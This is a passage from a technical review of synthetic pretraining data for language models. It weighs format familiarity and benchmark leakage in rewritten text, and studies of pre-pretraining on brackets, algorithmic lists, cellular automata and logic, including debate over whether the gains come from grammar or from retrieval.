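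### Familiar formats and leaked questions

A model that has read thousands of questions and answers may do better on a test because it recognises the format. The results for DatologyAI's 1-billion-weight model partly fit this explanation. Training it on BeyondWeb instead of RedPajama raised its scores by about 15 and 10 points on two sets of school science questions, but by only 2 to 4 points on two tests of completing everyday sentences. The science scores might also have risen because the rewritten pages explained science better. DatologyAI found that adding conversational text, which makes up only 2.7% of the web, improved scores, but the benefit soon levelled off. So the format probably explains some of the gain but not all of it.

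Kang and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring loss on varied English text instead of answers to questions. They also checked whether rewritten pages helped only because their word frequencies were closer to those of the test text. Ordinary web pages were closer, yet mixtures with rewritten text gave better results. In the experiment with limited real text, Roberts and colleagues rewrote some pages as lists of frequently asked questions. But at the two smallest budgets, their largest model predicted the answers to benchmark questions better without rewritten text, so familiarity with the format evidently did not make up for the loss of real text.

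Leaked test questions are harder to rule out. A writing model that has seen a benchmark could reproduce its questions in different words, and a search for exact copies would miss them. The best protection is to train the writing model on the same documents as the model it teaches, so that the model used for comparison had access to the same leaks. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* does this, and Roberts and colleagues come close in their experiment with limited real text. Studies that use a ready-made model to rewrite text don't have this protection.

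EntiGraph's comparison with paraphrases is less vulnerable, because the same models wrote both kinds of text from the same articles, and neither was in question-and-answer form. Its advantage over paraphrases therefore probably comes from writing about connections. But its average score combines questions that the synthetic text had already answered with questions the trained model had to work out.

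To separate them, researchers could generate text about half of the connections in each article and test the model on the other half. They could also rewrite only half of the documents in a corpus and test the model on the rest. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented celebrities, varied biographies of some people made facts about others much easier to retrieve, which suggests that synthetic text about one half could improve accuracy on the other when the two are similar. If accuracy improved only on what the synthetic text covered, the model would have learned the inferences in that text but not how to make new ones.

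## Whether abstract synthetic data taught before language helps

Rewritten documents can improve a model by passing on knowledge from the model that rewrote them, or by leaking test questions. Strings of brackets or numbers contain neither, so if training on them makes a model better at language, the model must have learned an operation that language also uses, or started ordinary pretraining with better initial weights. Most experiments with this kind of training have found a small improvement, but researchers disagree about the cause.

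### Brackets, lists and grids

Pre-pretraining takes three steps:

1. A program generates sequences with no real-world content.
2. A model with random weights trains briefly to predict them.
3. Ordinary pretraining starts from the resulting weights instead of random ones.

Before ordinary pretraining begins, some researchers reset the token embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token, because a bracket has no counterpart among English words. Three kinds of sequence show what the model has to do:

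| Data | Sample | What the model has to compute |
|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck, with k types of bracket | ( [ ( ] ) ) | Which types of bracket are still open, since only those can close |
| Set, which removes duplicates | 7 3 7 9 3 → 7 3 9 | The next value in the input that it hasn't already written |
| A cellular automaton | 00010000, 00101000, 01000100 | The rule that turns each row into the next, and then the next row |

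In ordinary nested brackets, the last bracket to open must be the first to close. In k-Shuffle Dyck, pairs can cross, as the square pair crosses a round one in the sample. Some human languages, such as Swiss German, have grammatical links that cross in a similar way. A cellular automaton is a set of cells that all change at once by a fixed rule. In the sample, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, so the next row is 10101010.

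### Savings on ordinary text

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, studied which artificial languages help. They expected the best ones to have nested dependencies, as natural language does, and to be simple enough for a model to learn a rule that also works on longer strings. They trained Pythia models with 160 million weights on four artificial languages and then on web text.

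k-Shuffle Dyck, which meets both conditions, lowered the loss on web text most, followed by nested brackets of several types. Both worked better than an opening phase of the same kind on ordinary web text. Random strings made the model worse than no pre-pretraining at all, and a copying language, with strings such as 123123, did not help. More was not better either. The best dose of k-Shuffle Dyck was the smallest they tried, 500 steps or about 30 million tokens, and larger doses gave worse results.

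They then tested a model with a billion weights. Without pre-pretraining, it took 1.63 billion tokens of web text to reach its final loss. When it was first trained briefly on brackets, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer.

To check whether the rule mattered, Hu and colleagues generated strings that matched the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples in k-Shuffle Dyck but didn't follow its rule. These strings worked less well than real k-Shuffle Dyck strings, though they worked better the more closely they matched its frequencies. Simple statistics may therefore account for some, but not all, of the benefit.

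In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 124 million weights on the output of short algorithms, such as Sort, Set and Union (which merges two lists without duplicates), before ordinary pretraining. After 2.1 million tokens of this data, a model reached the usual loss with 55% of the usual web text, and a model for code needed 67% of the usual code. A model for written mathematics problems needed 86% of the usual data after 10.4 million tokens. A larger model, with 1.3 billion weights, needed 66% of the usual web text after 82 million tokens of Union data.

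The researchers also used very small networks to test which skills each kind of data improves. In one test, a network saw 30 pairs of symbols and then had to give the partner of one symbol. Networks with no pre-pretraining got 11% right, while networks first trained on nested brackets got 98%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers scrambled the order of the training sequences. It also mostly disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. The benefit therefore does not come from the sizes alone.

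### Richer rules

A model trained on one bracket language practises one rule. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) gave every sequence a new rule, much as Lake and Baroni gave every practice task a new grammar. Seungwook Han, who co-led the study, had earlier blamed next-token prediction for patchy generalisation, but here he and his colleagues kept next-token prediction and changed the data.

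Their automaton is a grid of 12 × 12 cells, each in one of ten states. The rule is a small neural network with random weights, which determines each cell's next state from the three-by-three square around it. The researchers cut each grid into 36 two-by-two blocks and gave each of the 10,000 possible blocks its own token. A sequence of 2,048 tokens covers just over 50 successive grids. Some random rules soon produce repetitive grids, so the researchers kept only sequences that an ordinary compression program could not shrink to less than half their size.

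The rule behind these grids is new to the model, so the model has to infer it from the earlier grids rather than rely on general knowledge. This is a form of in-context learning.

Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million tokens of grids before ordinary pretraining. A model with 3 billion weights, then trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text, ended with a perplexity about 6% lower than a model trained without the grids, and reached that model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. In a separate comparison, starting with the grids also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of natural language, almost ten times as much data. The researchers suggest that a model early in training learns mostly shallow patterns from text, whereas predicting the grids requires it to infer a rule.

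Gains on reasoning tests were less consistent. With 32 attempts at each problem, success on school mathematics rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. With four attempts, success on a mixed set of reasoning tasks rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The improvement on short programming problems was not statistically significant.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used formal logic, which they think has more in common with language than brackets or sorting do. They collected 247 rules of inference and wrote a program that starts from a conclusion and works backwards to premises that would prove it. To reach "Q or P", for example, it might choose these premises:

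- If G, then Q.
- If F, then P.
- G or F.

The program can then lengthen the proof by deriving each premise from others. In training, the model receives the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion, and writes the next step. The training data also includes copies of each proof with different letters, to make the model less likely to rely on particular symbols.

Every step in this data follows a valid rule, so the data avoids the wrong solutions that the K2 team left in its synthetic mathematics. Reasoning Core, another generator of symbolic problems, checks its answers with separate solver programs.

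Cheng and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text:

| Training before language | Perplexity on new text | Average accuracy on 17 small tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Set, Sort and Union, mixed | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Nested and shuffled brackets, mixed | 11.074 | 80.3% |
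| Logic | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The tasks included changing the form of a word, editing strings and answering questions about a passage. The logic model reached 80% on them with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the ordinary model. But it predicted text no better than the model trained on brackets, and only 1% better than the ordinary model. If the scores are a fair comparison, this is another case in which models with similar losses have different abilities.

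The difference is probably smaller than these results suggest. Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80% on it, so they would have dropped any task that only the ordinary model did well on. This filter doesn't explain why logic beat brackets by seven points, but the model with the highest scores also had the most influence on which tasks were kept.

### Which layers carry the benefit

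Each layer of these models has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each position separately. Researchers can find out which part the benefit comes from by keeping the pre-pretrained weights in one and resetting the other.

Jiang and colleagues found that the MLP weights mattered more than the attention weights for web text. A model that kept only its MLP weights reached the usual loss with 42% of the usual text, compared with 55% when it kept both. For code without comments, keeping only the attention weights worked best. Keeping both generally helped with text that mixes language with code or mathematics.

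Lee and colleagues found nearly the opposite for web text. Resetting attention did the most damage, and keeping the MLP weights made the model worse. They think the MLPs had learned statistics that apply only to the grids. The difference in training data may explain the disagreement, since Jiang and colleagues used short lists and Lee and colleagues used long series of grids, but no study has yet tested both kinds of data in the same model with the same method.

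Hu and colleagues provide better evidence that models keep using what they learned. They identified the half of a model's attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. (Heads are units that share the work of attention in a layer.) After the model had trained on web text, they switched off the other half. The model predicted text and judged grammar better with the bracket heads than when randomly chosen sets of the same size were left on, though not as well as with all its heads.

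Lee and colleagues looked for attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Such heads let a model continue a pattern that has appeared once in the prompt. Models trained on the grids had 22 times as many as models with random weights. This shows that the grids teach this operation, but a model trained on ordinary text would develop such heads too.

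### A larger test

Most of these experiments used small models and little text. A head start from synthetic data could easily disappear with longer training, or matter less in models large enough to learn the same operations from text. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with between 500 million and 7 billion weights on four mixtures of web text, code and mathematics, and evaluated them on ten benchmarks of reading, science, common sense and word prediction.

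Each pre-pretrained model first trained on synthetic data for 500 steps, about a billion tokens. In the main runs, it then trained on 21 billion tokens of the ordinary mixture. When the synthetic data was k-Shuffle Dyck, average scores rose by 0.8 percentage points in models with 500 million weights, 1.4 points with 1 billion and 1.3 points with 3 billion. When the researchers used more of the ordinary mixture for those 500 steps instead, scores barely changed.

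The gains lasted in longer runs. Pre-pretrained models with 3 billion weights were still ahead after 100 billion tokens, by 1.2 points on one mixture and 1.6 on another. On one of these mixtures, the pre-pretrained model scored 62.3% after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 62.0% after 84 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore estimate that pre-pretraining saves at least 21 billion tokens. This opening phase takes about 1% of the computing in a run of 100 billion tokens.

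A model with 7 billion weights gained less, an average of 0.6 points over a run of 75.5 billion tokens. Large models may still benefit from brackets, since this one had trained on only about a third as many tokens per weight as the 3-billion-weight models, and its largest gain, 1.0 point, came at the end.

Most of these results come from single runs. The researchers repeated one comparison three times with different random starting weights and found gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so that result is unlikely to be due to chance. But one of the four mixtures, used to train OLMo3, gave no gain in models with either 1 billion or 3 billion weights, and they could not explain why.

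They did rule out the possibility that code and mathematics make brackets redundant. Raising the share of mathematics in one mixture from 1.3% to 17% left the gain at about 2 points. Removing all the web text, leaving only code and mathematics, reduced the gain to 0.2 points. However, the benchmarks mostly test ordinary language, which a model can hardly learn from code. Lee and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues found that pre-pretraining improved the prediction of code itself, so it may have helped here too without affecting the benchmark scores.

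### Grammar or retrieval

Hu and colleagues think brackets teach a model to handle the nested structure of sentences. In their experiments, all four artificial languages improved scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, while the opening phase on web text did not. Yamaguchi and colleagues think brackets instead teach a model to retrieve information from earlier in a text.

The results are good evidence against the grammar explanation. k-Shuffle Dyck raised BLiMP scores in nine of the 12 combinations of model size and data mixture in the main runs, but the average gain was larger than its usual variation between checkpoints in only one. The average gain in the overall benchmark score was larger than its usual variation in ten. In one of the long runs, the final pre-pretrained model was 15.5 points worse at grammar than the ordinary model but 1.6 points better on the benchmarks.

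BLiMP scores also varied so much during training that testing only the last checkpoint was often misleading. One model appeared to have gained 2.9 points at the last checkpoint, but its average over the second half of training was slightly below the ordinary model's. Earlier studies that reported grammar gains of a few points may have been measuring this kind of variation.

The retrieval test used passages in which a list of nouns appears twice. A model that can look back at the first list should predict the second easily. k-Shuffle Dyck lowered the loss on these passages in all 12 combinations, and in seven the improvement was larger than its variation between checkpoints. The most reliable benchmark gains were on tests that depend on an earlier part of a passage, such as predicting the passage's last word.

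The researchers also compared four kinds of synthetic data in models with 3 billion weights. The figures are average changes across the four mixtures, and a negative change in loss is an improvement:

| Training before language | Benchmarks | BLiMP | Loss on passages with repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 points | +0.5 points | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers that show which ones match | +0.9 points | +0.6 points | −0.044 |
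| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 points | +1.3 points | −0.082 |
| Set | −7.2 points | −2.3 points | +0.587 |

The automata have no nested grammar, yet they helped about as much as brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that brackets and automata both require a model to find a particular earlier position, such as the matching bracket or the same cell in the previous grid. They argue that Set only requires a record of which values have appeared.

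Retrieval fits the results better than grammar does, but the case for it has several weaknesses. The loss on the passages is an average over all the words, including the first list, so a model that had only become better at predicting text would also have a lower loss. The retrieval score and the benchmark scores also don't always improve together. On the OLMo3 mixture, cellular automata clearly improved the retrieval score but not the benchmarks. In one of the three repeated runs, the benchmarks improved by 1.9 points while the retrieval score got slightly worse.

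The tasks also don't divide as neatly as the explanation requires. A model can predict k-Shuffle Dyck by counting the open brackets of each type, without finding any particular one. In Jiang and colleagues' small networks, nested brackets greatly improved retrieval, but shuffled brackets with four or eight types did not improve it. Hu and colleagues' copying language seems to require almost nothing but retrieval, yet it did not help. This may be because the model always looks back the same distance within a string, so it never has to search for what it needs.

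A more direct test would use synthetic data in which the only thing to learn is how to find an earlier item, and would vary how far back that item is. If Yamaguchi and colleagues are right, training on longer distances should help most with questions that depend on distant parts of a text.

### Why Set helped in one study and did harm in another

Set was among the best kinds of data that Jiang and colleagues tried, while in Yamaguchi and colleagues' test it cost models 7.2 points. The two groups used it very differently:

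| | Jiang and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | About 124 million | 3 billion |
| Amount of Set data | A few million tokens | About 1 billion tokens |
| Length | Lists of up to 64 symbols, plus the answer | Documents of 2,048 numbers |
| Different symbols | 100 | 999 |
| What the loss covers | The answer only | Every token |
| Weights carried into pretraining | All except the token embeddings | All |

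The lack of retrieval is a doubtful explanation for the harm. Set requires more than keeping a record, because a model writing the unique values in order has to find its place in the input and move on to the next value it hasn't used. Jiang and colleagues found that Set can teach retrieval. Networks that kept only the attention weights from Set got 89% right on the test with 30 pairs, against 11% without pre-pretraining. Networks that kept all their weights got only 19%, which suggests that Set can leave the rest of a network in a state that interferes with later learning. Yamaguchi and colleagues carried over all the weights, including the token embeddings.

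Another likely cause is that the model was trained to predict every token, including the input to Set, which is random and so can't be predicted. If the program picked its 999 values evenly, nearly two-thirds of each document would be random numbers. Hu and colleagues found that training on random numbers makes a model worse at language. Half of each string in their copying language is also random, which could be why that language didn't help. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by training only on the answers.

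There may also have been too much synthetic data. Jiang and colleagues found that Set helped most when the model had learned it moderately well, and less with longer training on it. But a large amount doesn't always do harm. Cheng and colleagues pre-pretrained a model on about 2.5 billion tokens of a mixture of Set, Sort and Union, and it performed about as well as one with no pre-pretraining.

In Yamaguchi and colleagues' runs, models trained on Set scored lower on average, but their scores also swung by about as much from one checkpoint to the next. That looks more like unstable training than a missing skill. Researchers could check by repeating the large test with the loss computed only on the answers, and then with fresh token embeddings.

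### How far the advantage reaches

Pre-pretraining takes little compute and gives a model a small advantage, which lasted through the longest runs tested, at about 100 billion tokens. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 22 trillion tokens, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last through a full-sized run. Even if it did, a gain of one or two points from better use of context would fall well short of full generalisation.

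Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do most pretraining on synthetic data, using a small, carefully chosen set of text to teach meaning. The evidence so far doesn't support replacing much text. When each grid cell could take ten or fifteen states, the benefit stopped growing as they added more synthetic data, although it kept growing with only two states. Hu and colleagues' results also got worse when they used more than a small amount of bracket data. A model seems to learn fairly quickly whatever it can from a simple generator.

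The model also learns specific skills from each dataset. In Jiang and colleagues' small networks, training on nested brackets raised accuracy on retrieval from 11% to 98% but lowered accuracy on addition with reversed digits from 76% to 36%. A different automaton, with a single fixed rule, raised accuracy on addition to 91% but did not improve retrieval. If abstract data taught a general ability to learn rules, one good dataset should have helped with both.

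Developers may be able to combine such skills. The researchers built a network with attention weights from Set and MLP weights from the automaton, then trained it on four tasks. It averaged 89%, compared with 57% for a network with no pre-pretraining. This supports designing data to teach particular operations, but developers would have to decide which operations a model needs and find data that teaches each one.

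Abstract data can't supply missing facts either, since a string of brackets doesn't contain the name of a village's mayor. It could still help a model learn such facts from fewer examples or use them more flexibly, but average scores and perplexity can't show whether it does. To test this, researchers could pre-pretrain a model on abstract data, repeat the experiments with invented biographies, and check whether the model needs fewer wordings of a fact before it can answer questions about it.
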